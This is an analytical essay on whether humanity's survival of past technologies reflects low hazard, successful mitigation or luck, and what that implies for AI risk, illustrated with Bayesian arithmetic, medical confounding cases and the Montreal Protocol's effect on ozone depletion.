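# Why past technologies did not destroy us, and what the reason implies for AI

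## What are the rival explanations of humanity's survival so far?

Over the past ten thousand years people have domesticated plants, learned to make gunpowder and antibiotics, burned coal and split the atom, and the human population has grown about a thousandfold. Several of these inventions have killed on an enormous scale, but no technology has yet destroyed the civilisation that invented it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom finds only partial exceptions in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019): European ships and weapons wrecked societies in the Americas and Australia that had not invented them, and the people of Easter Island may have cut down the forests they depended on.

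Many people take this record as reassurance about artificial intelligence. Their argument, the argument from past survival, is that earlier technologies also caused alarm and civilisation survived all of them, so it will probably survive AI. Fortune (2023) reported that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen likened the present fear to a moral panic. The strength of this argument depends on why civilisation survived, and people disagree about that.

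The low-hazard explanation is that past technologies were never dangerous enough to bring civilisation down. The mitigation explanation is that some were dangerous enough, but people contained the danger with treaties, safety devices, inspections and restraint. The luck explanation is that people only partly contained the danger, so a substantial chance of catastrophe remained, but by luck none occurred.

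The physicist Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) extends the low-hazard view to future technologies. His "Friendly World Hypothesis" holds that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make its end nearly inevitable, even with governance as patchy as today's. Nielsen held this view implicitly for most of his life but now takes the opposite view seriously. The investor Vijay Pande, writing in Fortune (2023), holds a relaxed version of the mitigation view. He argues that society adjusted to electricity and cars by working out safety measures along the way, and will do the same with AI. Bostrom says we have "just been lucky" and denies that care or wisdom had much to do with our survival. Benoît Pelopidas's *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020) adds that political and military leaders have long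 acknowledged the role of luck in nuclear affairs, while scholars have failed to account for it.

Experts disagree widely about the risk from even a single technology. Bostrom cites a 2013 estimate by Lundgren, based on a set of near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had a less than even chance of avoiding nuclear war. He also cites Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, two prominent scholars of international security, who think the probability of such a war was very low throughout the Cold War.

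### Two kinds of luck

Bostrom uses "luck" in two senses, one of which is luck in which technologies we happen to discover. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that draws it. Nobody has drawn one yet. His main example is the atomic bomb, which turned out to need several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, when for all anyone knew beforehand it might have been easy to make. Since the world is less dangerous when bombs are hard to make, this is really the low-hazard explanation, with the added claim that the hazard could have been higher.

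Luck in the outcome, unlike luck in the draw, means that the technology was dangerous but the war or accident that might well have happened did not. Only this is the luck explanation in the strict sense, and Lundgren's estimate is an example of it. If civilisation was lucky in the draw, the old technologies are fairly safe and the worry is about the next one, but if it was lucky in the outcome, the old technologies still pose the same risk today.

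One episode from nuclear history does not fit clearly under either explanation. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the air or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed this. Nine years later, scientists calculated that the Castle Bravo test would yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15, because an isotope of lithium that they had assumed would contribute nothing added to the explosion. Bostrom thinks it fortunate that the mistake was in the later calculation and not the earlier one. The 1945 test was physically incapable of igniting the atmosphere, but given what anyone could know that morning, there was some risk that it would. Claims about how dangerous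 a past technology was should therefore specify whether they refer to the physical risk or to the risk given what people could know at the time. Only the second kind of estimate is available when making decisions about a new technology.

### What to subtract

Three terms do most of the work in comparing the explanations. Intrinsic hazard is the chance that a technology causes catastrophe if nobody takes measures aimed at that danger and all else stays the same. Mitigation is any measure that lowers the chance or the size of the harm. Residual risk is what remains after mitigation, and it is the only one of the three on which a record of survival bears directly. The United Nations disaster office uses the last two words in much the same way: UNDRR's *Residual risk* (2017) covers the risk that remains even when effective measures are in place. (Climate policy is an exception. There "mitigation"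 means cutting greenhouse gas emissions.)

Intrinsic hazard is hard to estimate because nobody ever observes it. Someone has to decide which safety measures to imagine away. Corporate risk managers have the same problem with what they call inherent risk, usually defined as risk in the absence of controls. Rachel Slabotsky, in *Inherent Risk vs. Residual Risk Explained in 90 Seconds*, describes clients who thought they had estimated it but had removed only some of their controls. A true absence of controls would mean no locks on any door and no background checks or interviews for staff, and almost any scenario would then look terrible. A working group of the FAIR Institute, a risk-analysis association, concluded that nobody can strip all the controls out of an organisation, because so many of them are part of how it runs. Stanford University's *Definition of Inherent Risk* removes only the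 plans and actions of the leadership.

The choice of which safeguards to subtract changes the answer a good deal. Suppose, with invented figures, that a technology would have a 20 per cent chance of causing catastrophe within a century in a world with no courts, professional standards or safety rules. Ordinary law and competent engineering reduce this to 5 per cent, and a treaty aimed at the danger reduces it to 1 per cent. An analyst who subtracts all these safeguards will report an intrinsic hazard of 20 per cent and credit mitigation with a twentyfold reduction. An analyst who subtracts only the treaty will report 5 per cent and a fivefold reduction. Both agree on every fact, including a residual risk of 1 per cent, but they will still disagree about whether the technology was intrinsically dangerous.

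Ordinary engineering is harder to classify than liability law or commercial self-interest. UNDRR's *Mitigation* includes engineering techniques and hazard-resistant construction, which makes sense for earthquakes because the earthquake exists apart from the building. With a technology, the danger and the engineering are part of the same design. A boiler has to hold its pressure to work, so its maker would want that even if burst boilers hurt nobody, whereas a relief valve is there because boilers burst.

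A workable rule is to classify measures by their purpose. A measure is mitigation if a government, a company, an engineer or anyone else took it because of the danger. General arrangements that would exist anyway are part of the baseline. For example, the old principle that people pay for the damage they cause is baseline, while a special liability regime for nuclear power stations is mitigation. Similarly, an airline's wish to protect its passengers and its ticket sales is baseline, but the inspections it pays for as a result are mitigation. One drawback of this rule is that we have to imagine an airline that badly wants safe aircraft and does nothing to get them. Nuclear deterrence is even harder to classify. Waltz's low estimate of the chance of war rests on the fear of retaliation. He belongs with the mitigation explanation if that fear counts as a safety measure, and with low hazard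 if it is simply a feature of the world into which the bomb arrived.

This distinction matters because baseline protections don't work equally well against every danger. A company takes care over harms it will have to pay for, but it cannot pay more than it owns. Liability and self-interest did a lot to make ordinary products tolerable, but they don't protect against a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt the company and close the courts. Anyone who expects AI to be safe because its makers have every commercial reason to make it so is relying on these baseline protections, and needs to show that they would work against a catastrophe of that size.

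Bostrom's baseline is what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when vital security interests are at stake. Human motives also vary widely. Many people and states act from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. This is roughly the present world order, which includes police, courts, markets and engineering schools that work imperfectly. Bostrom's own example is that murder continues in states that try to prevent it.

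To serve as the baseline for intrinsic hazard, Bostrom's condition has to keep its three general features but leave out measures aimed at the technology in question. The present order includes such measures. Bostrom partly credits the nuclear treaties and other efforts against proliferation for there being only nine nuclear-armed states. His own test is whether a technology would devastate civilisation unless the world acquired far stronger policing or global governance than it has ever had. A technology that existing treaties just manage to hold in check would not be a black ball on his definition, but its intrinsic hazard could still be high.

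The phrase "all else stays the same" also matters. Nielsen at first supposed that physics and the general level of technology determine whether a simple recipe for mass destruction exists, but later thought this too simple. Whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends partly on which antibodies people's immune systems can make, which is an accident of history.

### Before the accident or after it

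Cars spread before seatbelts did, and manufacturers and legislators learned from the crashes. This is adaptive mitigation, the kind Pande has in mind when he expects AI to follow the car. Anticipatory mitigation comes before the harm, as when a parent fits a stair gate before the baby can crawl. The parent can still learn from what has happened to other people's babies. Anticipation without any precedent, like Teller's worry about the atmosphere, is rarer and much harder to do well.

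Adaptation works only if early accidents are small enough to learn from and there is time to act on the lesson. Bostrom and van der Merwe, in *How vulnerable is the world?*, imagine a case where neither condition holds. Biologists publish a new technique, two days later a blogger explains how anyone could use it for mass destruction, and the monitoring system that might catch misusers would take years to build. A history of successful adaptation is good evidence about dangers that begin with small accidents, but not about a danger whose first accident is the catastrophe.

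### Mixed cases, and what counts as a catastrophe

Several explanations can apply to the same technology, so the question is how much each factor contributed. With nuclear weapons, the hazard is lower because the material is hard to make (unlike in Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment), the non-proliferation treaty restricts who can get it, and there were also close calls. The factors also affect one another. In *What Luck Has to Do With It*, Tyrus Kalanyos studied two scares of 1983, one around the NATO exercise Able Archer and the other a Soviet false alarm, and found that lucky escapes can lead to mitigation by making decision-makers more cautious. Containing a danger well can have the opposite effect, because people may conclude that there was never any danger. This is known as the preparedness paradox.

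The definition of catastrophe also matters. Bostrom defines the devastation of civilisation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. This is a very high bar. With eight billion people alive, it means 1.2 billion deaths, which as a share of population is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza. In the Great Depression, world output fell by perhaps 15 per cent and mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom also considers a higher bar, human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, but chooses the lower one because people would accept drastic precautions to prevent catastrophes much less severe than extinction.

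A danger can therefore be grave enough to justify a treaty without coming close to threatening civilisation. Without a clear line between these two levels of danger, an optimist can dismiss every past disaster because civilisation survived, and a pessimist can treat an accident that killed a few hundred people as proof that technology nearly destroyed us. A precaution that prevented a million deaths is evidence that mitigation works, but is not by itself evidence that mitigation saved civilisation.

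### Only survivors can look

Another reason to be wary of the record is observation selection, meaning that nobody could be around to see a different one. Tegmark and Bostrom, in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), point out that observers can only find that their own species has survived so far, however great the danger was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, in *Anthropic Shadow*, conclude that estimates based on observed frequencies will systematically understate the risk of catastrophes that leave no observers. The blogger Cold Button Issues, in *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, applies the point to failed predictions of doom, since no one lives to see such a prediction come true. If the effect is as strong as these writers claim, survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

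Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks the effect makes essentially no difference to the estimate. Suppose a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but that is no evidence for the diet, because the researcher chose people who were still alive. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached a hundred, that would be strong evidence. Thomas argues that long survival is evidence of low risk, much as in the second case. Observers who have survived a long time tend to see fewer past disasters than the true rate would suggest, but surviving that long is also more likely when the rate is low, and in his model the two effects cancel. His argument seems right for the simple, repeated kind of danger he models. The dispute is about catastrophes that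 leave no survivors. One that barely met Bostrom's threshold could leave 85 per cent of humanity alive, and the survivors would know it had happened.

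## Can the survival record alone tell harmlessness from containment?

Even if Thomas is right that long survival is ordinary evidence of low risk, it is evidence only about residual risk, the risk that remains after containment. Simple arithmetic shows how much this limits the argument from past survival.

### What twenty survivals can show

Suppose each technology has an intrinsic hazard h and mitigation prevents a share m of it, leaving a residual risk r = h(1 − m). If r is the same for every technology and the risks are independent, a civilisation survives n technologies with probability (1 − r)^n. Hazard and mitigation affect this probability only through r. Two historians who disagree about how dangerous technology is and how much safety measures achieve should therefore expect the same probability of survival if their figures give the same r.

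Take twenty technologies, with invented figures for the three explanations:

| Explanation | Hazard (h) | Share prevented (m) | Residual risk (r) | Chance of surviving all twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low hazard | 1% | 0 | 1% | about 82% |
| Mitigation | 10% | 90% | 1% | about 82% |
| Luck | 10% | 0 | 10% | about 12% |

As Thomas explains, a new fact shifts probability towards the hypotheses that made it likely, in proportion to how likely they made it. Survival had an 82 per cent chance under both low hazard and mitigation, so it leaves the odds between them unchanged. Someone who started out thinking low hazard nine times as likely as mitigation should still think so, even after two hundred survivals. Survival had only a 12 per cent chance under luck, so the record multiplies the odds of each of the other explanations against luck by about 6.7. A person who began with a third of their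 confidence on each would end with about 46.5 per cent on low hazard, the same on mitigation and 7 per cent on luck.

The tie does not depend on these particular figures. A hazard of 2 per cent with half of it prevented also leaves 1 per cent, as does a hazard of 100 per cent with 99 per cent of it prevented. The record is therefore compatible with all twenty technologies being certain to destroy civilisation without mitigation. Nobody believes that, given what people know about bicycles and antibiotics, but the fact of survival doesn't rule it out.

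The result against luck is less secure than the tie between harmlessness and containment, because the 6.7 to 1 ratio is not adjusted for observation selection. If a failure would have left no observers, and Ćirković and colleagues are right about what follows from that, the ratio shrinks towards 1 to 1. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* avoids this problem for natural disasters by using the ages of planets instead of the fact of survival, but there is no comparable independent measure for technologies.

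The ratio of 6.7 to 1 also depends on assuming a residual risk of 10 per cent per technology under the luck explanation. At 3 per cent, which is still alarming for a single technology, the chance of surviving all twenty is 54 per cent and the ratio is only 1.5 to 1. The nuclear case alone is a single trial. If the chance of avoiding nuclear war was 50 per cent, slightly higher than Lundgren's estimate, survival is evidence against that view by only 2 to 1, even compared with the view that war was impossible.

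Medical statisticians have a rule of thumb for estimating the risk of a harm that has not yet occurred. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) is a short reminder in the British Medical Journal, for surgeons reporting series of operations without a death, that a complication absent from a series may still happen. Under the "rule of three" given in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, if none of n patients suffered the harm, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability is 3/n. The rule works for samples above thirty. For twenty technologies without a catastrophe, the exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 14 per cent for the probability that any one technology causes a catastrophe. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about three hundred technologies without a catastrophe.

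When an event has never happened, the estimate of its risk also depends heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting advice, as they do for the twenty technologies. If an analyst starts by treating every residual risk from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, the estimated risk for the twenty-first technology is about 4.5 per cent. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to very low and very high risks and yields about 2.4 per cent. The paper advises analysts to be candid rather than conservative, and to include everything else they know. For technologies, that means chemistry, engineering and the history of safety measures, which any argument about h must eventually rest on.

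### The asthma patients

Medicine has a well-documented case of the same ambiguity. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. One program, which produced readable rules, learned from the records that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than the others.

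The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that these patients died less often than average. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher than average. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have sent home some of the patients who most needed to be admitted. This is confounding by treatment, in which the people in most danger get the most care, and the care hides how much danger they were in. In the model's terms, asthma patients had a high h and a high m, but the program had data only on r.

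A more accurate program would not have helped, because the pattern accurately described what happened to patients under the care they received. The neural networks performed best in the project, but the researchers decided against using them on patients. They reasoned that if the rules had picked up the asthma pattern, the networks had too, perhaps along with other patterns that nobody could read. Doctors could see the mistake because they knew, from outside the data, what asthma does to the lungs and where the patients had gone.

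Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of model on 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 10.86 per cent had died. It found the asthma pattern again, and it also scored chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as lowering the risk of death. The researchers suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, but say that someone would have to investigate before removing the two patterns from the model. Historians of technology are often in a similar position. They can see that harm was rare and that people took many precautions, and it is plausible that the precautions kept harm rare, but the low rate of harm cannot confirm this.

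Doctors are still working on this problem. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, point out that the model whose warnings prompt the most effective treatment may look the least accurate. *Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario* explains that a model would ideally be built on patients who have not yet been treated, but this is difficult because doctors treat people according to the risk they perceive. An untreated patient's risk corresponds to a technology's intrinsic hazard. Doctors can compare thousands of patients, some of them untreated, but there is only one global civilisation to study.

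### Friedman's thermostat

Economists know a more general version of this problem. *The success of monetarism and the death of the correlation* quotes Milton Friedman, who wrote that around 1985 the Federal Reserve seemed to have acquired the thermostat it had always sought. Until then, its own swings in money growth had been a major source of instability. Afterwards, it adjusted the money supply to offset changes in output and in how fast money changed hands. When a central bank does this well, the link between money growth and inflation fades from the statistics, even though money matters as much as before.

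The economist Nick Rowe retold the idea with a car, in a post that The American Prospect quoted at length. A passenger who knows nothing about driving watches a skilled driver hold a steady speed on a hilly road. The passenger sees the speed stay the same as the pedal and the road go up and down, and concludes that neither pedals nor hills affect speed. Statistical controls don't help, because the pedal and the hills move in perfect step and no regression can separate their effects.

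Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, measured this in a simulation. A random disturbance pushes a quantity about, and a controller keeps adjusting its output to push the quantity back to its target. The controller's output acted directly on the quantity, yet the correlation between them was 0.002. The correlation between the disturbance and the quantity was 0.043, also too small to distinguish from zero. The disturbance and the controller's output had no direct connection, but their correlation was −0.999. Collecting more data does not make the missing correlations appear, because the controller keeps the quantity steady despite the disturbance.

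When people match safety measures closely to the danger, technologies with very different hazards can have the same accident record. Suppose three technologies have hazards of 2, 10 and 50 per cent, and regulators prevent 50, 90 and 98 per cent of the harm, respectively. Each then has a residual risk of 1 per cent. Anyone who compares the three accident records will find that the most dangerous technology did no worse than the mildest, and that strict regulation achieved no more than light regulation. These findings describe the outcomes correctly but are badly wrong about the causes, since the records match only because regulators prevented a larger share of the harm where the hazard was greater.

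Fixed precautions, by contrast, leave the order of danger visible in the accident record. If regulators had applied the same rules to all three technologies and stopped 90 per cent of the harm in each, the residual risks would have been 0.2, 1 and 5 per cent. Kennaway draws a similar contrast between a ball in a bowl, which shifts in proportion to how hard something pushes it, and an active controller, which leaves no such trace of the push. A flat accident record is therefore most ambiguous in fields where regulators are attentive and well informed.

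Clumsy control can mislead in another way. Rowe describes a driver who underestimates hills and presses the accelerator on the way up, but not enough, so the car slows. A passenger who sees the pedal go down and the speed drop may conclude that the pedal is a brake. Similarly, if regulators underestimate the most dangerous technologies, those technologies will have both the strictest rules and the most accidents, and a careless observer will conclude that the rules cause the accidents.

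### Four kinds of evidence that can break the tie

The remedy in all these cases is to find a situation in which m changed and h did not. Three ways of doing that use real events, and a fourth uses a simulation.

Comparing places or times with different precautions can help distinguish harmlessness from containment. Suppose twenty regions used the same technology without precautions and none came to harm. The chance of this is 82 per cent if each region's risk without precautions is 1 per cent, and 12 per cent if it is 10 per cent, so the result favours low hazard over mitigation by 6.7 to 1. If all twenty regions had taken precautions, the same result would not have favoured either explanation.

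Comparing places that took different precautions can mislead, because places usually take precautions for a reason. A country with no earthquake code may have no earthquakes, so comparing it with Japan would repeat the asthma mistake. The comparison is most informative when precautions differed for reasons unrelated to the danger, such as a budget cut or a border drawn long before. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend that hospitals create such differences deliberately by choosing at random which wards or hospitals will use a prediction model, though they concede that such trials are costly, slow and sometimes unethical. Nobody can assign arms treaties at random. One place's precautions may also protect another that has none, as when a country without export controls cannot buy dangerous material because its neighbours restrict their exports.

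**World-avoided models** simulate what would have happened had people never taken a given measure. Unlike the other tests, they estimate the hazard from its mechanism, without waiting for outcomes. If the physics shows that an unregulated substance would have done enormous harm, regulation explains the harmless record. The closest thing in medicine is what Balcarcel and colleagues call prediction under intervention, which estimates how a patient would fare under a specified treatment. When the data come from ordinary practice, such estimates rest on strong assumptions about unmeasured factors.

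A world-avoided model is more trustworthy when scientists have checked its mechanism against something other than the disputed outcome. They can do this for a pollutant with laboratory chemistry and atmospheric measurements, but they have no comparable way to check what a general would have done in a crisis without a particular safeguard. The simulation also removes only the measure its builders chose. If, without the treaty, people would have noticed the early damage and acted in some other way, then the treaty made less difference than the simulation suggests, even though the intrinsic hazard was just as high.

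**What happens when a safeguard fails.** Rowe suggests watching the car on a hill so steep that it slows even with the pedal on the floor. The driver can no longer compensate, so the hill's effect becomes visible. A lapse in protection similarly exposes a technology's underlying hazard, but a harmful lapse is much stronger evidence than a harmless one. With the figures used above, a complete lapse had a 99 per cent chance of being harmless under low hazard and 90 per cent under mitigation, so a harmless lapse favours low hazard by only 1.1 to 1. The chance of harm was 1 per cent under low hazard and 10 per cent under mitigation, so a harmful lapse favours mitigation by 10 to 1, and it takes many harmless lapses to outweigh it.

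In most real lapses, one barrier fails and another holds. One side then argues that the danger was small, and the other that the backup worked. Deciding between them requires knowing how far the event got and what stopped it. If a designed safeguard stopped it, that supports mitigation. If it ended because the wind changed, that supports luck, and if it had nowhere to spread, that supports low hazard. Only a detailed reconstruction can settle this, because a count of accidents per decade leaves out the twenty minutes in which someone nearly caused one. Kennaway gives a parallel example from electronics, in which widely spaced readings of the voltage and current in a capacitor look unrelated, and only measurements on a short timescale reveal that one drives the other.

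Suppose a government loosens its precautions so that m falls from 90 to 45 per cent. Under the mitigation explanation, the residual risk rises from 1 to 5.5 per cent, and the chance of getting through twenty more trials unharmed is about 32 per cent. Under the low-hazard explanation, the precautions were preventing nothing, so the risk stays at 1 per cent and the chance is still 82 per cent. Twenty more harmless trials therefore favour low hazard by about 2.5 to 1, which would raise someone's confidence in that explanation from 50 to about 72 per cent.

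That is modest evidence from a large relaxation. A smaller one, from 90 to 80 per cent, would yield only about 1.2 to 1 after twenty trials. Reaching 20 to 1 with the large relaxation would take about 65 trials without harm. If the mitigation explanation is right, twenty trials under the looser rules carry a 68 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe, so nobody should run this test deliberately when the catastrophe is the end of civilisation.

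People can study past relaxations of containment and harms far short of a catastrophe, but they then have to assume that the small harms share a mechanism with the large one. A researcher can learn something about falls from roofs by studying falls from ladders, but little about a laboratory's chance of starting a pandemic by studying its record of cut fingers.

The absence of harm after a rule is relaxed can mislead for other reasons too. Governments tend to relax the rules they think matter least, so the activities they deregulate are not a representative sample. Companies may keep their equipment and habits after the law lapses, in which case m has hardly changed in practice even though it has halved on paper. Other safeguards may also compensate for the relaxed rule. Kennaway notes that in some control systems, the lack of any response to an experimenter's push is a sign of a causal connection,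 because something must be counteracting the push.

### Where the model is weak

The formula assumes that the twenty technologies were independent trials, but they shared the same great powers and many of the same institutions. If a single common cause, such as whether the great powers kept talking to each other, had decided all twenty outcomes, they would amount to one trial. Survival would then have had a 99 per cent chance under low hazard or mitigation and a 90 per cent chance under luck, and the 6.7 to 1 ratio would fall to 1.1 to 1. The truth lies somewhere between these two cases, so the twenty survivals are weaker evidence than twenty independent trials would be.

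Counting technologies also ignores how long each has existed. When a drug trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. Duration matters for technologies too, because a weapon remains dangerous every year that it exists. Its safety record is therefore still incomplete, and a ten-year-old technology has only a short one.

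More importantly, the survival record cannot show whether the hazards were equal. If nineteen of the twenty technologies carried no risk and the remaining one carried a residual risk of 20 per cent, the chance of surviving them all would be 80 per cent, almost the same as the 82 per cent for twenty technologies at 1 per cent each. But with unequal hazards, the next invention's risk might be zero or 20 per cent rather than 1 per cent, depending on which of the earlier technologies it resembles. Anyone who applies the average risk to AI is making an assumption about which of them AI resembles.

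Finally, the model treats m as a single number, but people work harder on some dangers than on others. A technology with a hazard of 1 per cent and no precautions has a residual risk of 1 per cent, and so does one with a hazard of 50 per cent if precautions prevent 98 per cent of it. An analyst who averages the hazards (25.5 per cent) and the mitigation (49 per cent) and then applies the formula will get a residual risk of 13 per cent. The analyst may well attribute a record much better than that to luck, when the real reason is that people put their effort where the danger was. When people misjudge the danger, averaging underestimates the risk instead, because a serious hazard that nobody has noticed gets no mitigation. Hazard and mitigation therefore need separate estimates for each technology.

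## Did the Montreal Protocol avert a real catastrophe?

Surviving a technology does not by itself show whether it was harmless or well contained, but for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), scientists can work out the hazard from laboratory chemistry and measurements of the air. Companies began selling these compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine as refrigerants around 1930. CFCs do not burn and hardly react with anything, which made them much safer in a kitchen than the ammonia and sulphur dioxide they replaced. By the 1970s manufacturers were also using them in spray cans and insulating foam, and as solvents for cleaning electronics.

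### How chlorine destroys ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms to the molecule. Most of it is in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 30 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet radiation that would otherwise cause skin cancer and eye damage at the ground. CFCs get that far because they are so stable. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so air currents carry them upwards until they meet ultraviolet light strong enough to split off a chlorine atom. Two reactions follow:

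Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and then passes it to a loose oxygen atom, leaving only ordinary oxygen. The chlorine is a catalyst: it emerges unchanged, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a compound that doesn't react with ozone, such as hydrogen chloride. Bromine, which comes partly from the halons in fire extinguishers, works in a similar way and destroys far more ozone per atom.

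NOAA (2026), the American oceans and atmosphere agency, describes how a ring of winds called the polar vortex traps frigid air over Antarctica, where clouds form. Reactions on the cloud particles turn the inactive chlorine compounds back into forms that sunlight can split. When the sun returns in spring, it splits them, and the chlorine destroys much of the ozone within weeks. Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units, where 100 units would make a layer one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure, and they count anything below 220 as an ozone hole.

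Most CFCs stay in the air for many decades, so emissions build up over the years. If the world had only frozen its emissions at 1987 levels, concentrations would have kept rising for decades.

### From a calculation to a treaty

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorine from CFCs should destroy ozone, though nobody had yet observed any loss. American consumers began to avoid spray cans, and in 1978 the United States banned most CFC sprays. Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans. The four governments based these bans on the chemists' calculations, in anticipation of damage.

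They were not enough, because CFC use in refrigeration, foam and solvents kept growing. *Success of Montreal Protocol Demonstrated by Comparing High-Quality UV Measurements* (McKenzie, Bernhard and colleagues, 2019) puts the growth of ozone-depleting gases at 3.7 to 4 per cent a year during the 1970s and 1980s. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research and cooperation but not to any cuts. Two months later Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Halley Bay station had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. Models at the time had not predicted a loss like this.

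Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, without waiting for the results from research aircraft that were flying into the ozone hole in the weeks around that date. The aircraft found high levels of chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the reactions above) where ozone was low, which was the strongest evidence yet that CFCs were to blame. The treaty was adaptive in that people had already seen ozone disappear, but anticipatory about the harm they feared, since skin cancer can take decades to develop.

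The protocol originally required richer countries only to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the century and to freeze their use of halons. Under those terms, chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising. In 1990 the parties replaced the cuts with a full phase-out, and in 1992 they moved the CFC deadline for richer countries forward to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010.

Two other provisions made the schedules workable. Members could not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out to profit from CFCs lost suppliers and customers. From 1990, a Multilateral Fund also paid poorer countries' extra costs of meeting the schedules. An Executive Committee manages the fund, and the World Meteorological Organization's *Expanding the Watch* says that UN agencies and the World Bank carry out its projects. The treaty's Ozone Secretariat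 reported that in November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, of which $360 million is new money. Every country eventually joined the treaty.

The first substitutes, hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), still damage ozone, though less than the chemicals they replaced. Industry then moved to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the protocol's members agreed in Kigali to cut HFCs as well. World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

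### What the simulations leave out of history

In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues modelled a world without the Protocol in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, the best-known study of its kind. They let ozone-depleting gases grow by 3 per cent a year until 2065. The simulated world had lost 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. The polar ozone holes lasted all year. In the 2050s ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics collapsed, because changes in the circulation had cooled the air enough for Antarctic-style chemistry to begin there. Sunburning radiation in the northern mid-latitude summer more than doubled.

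These results depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. Between 1987 and 2065, a quantity grows tenfold at 3 per cent a year but only slightly more than doubles at 1 per cent. The 3 per cent rate was below the historical trend, so it was a cautious assumption for the 1990s, but nobody can say that it is cautious for the 2050s.

Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, avoided most of this difficulty by ending their simulations in 2013. They ran one atmospheric model twice with the actual weather, once with the observed amounts of chlorine and bromine and once with production of ozone-depleting chemicals growing by 3 per cent a year after 1987. This is close to the ideal test because both runs have the same weather, so it can't explain the difference in ozone between them.

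The Arctic stratosphere was unusually cold in the winter of 2010–11, and ozone there fell to a minimum of about 230 Dobson units, just above the threshold for a hole. The first model run reproduced this closely. When the model simulated the same winter with the extra chlorine expected without the Protocol, ozone fell below 120 units and the hole covered nearly 20 million square kilometres, about as large as the Antarctic holes of the 1990s. By 2013 the Antarctic hole would have been 40 per cent larger than it was. Ozone loss over the northern mid-latitudes, where most people in Europe and North America live, would have more than doubled to about 15 per cent.

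Chipperfield and colleagues also calculated that, without the Protocol, sunburning radiation in 2011 would have been 8 to 12 per cent higher in the most populated parts of Australia and New Zealand, and over 14 per cent higher in Britain. If people did not change their habits, a lasting rise of 5 per cent would be expected to increase the incidence of squamous cell carcinoma by about 15 per cent and basal cell carcinoma by about 8 per cent. These are the two most common skin cancers, and they rarely kill. The effect on melanoma, which kills more often, is less certain.

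The largest health estimate, published by the US Environmental Protection Agency in 2020, is that the treaty and its later amendments will prevent 443 million cases of skin cancer, about 2.3 million deaths from it and 63 million cataracts among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. The total is large partly because it covers more than two centuries of births. Many of the cases fall late in this century or in the next, when the assumption that nobody would have acted is hardest to believe. An earlier study cited by Chipperfield and colleagues went only to 2030 and found about 14 per cent fewer skin cancers a year worldwide.

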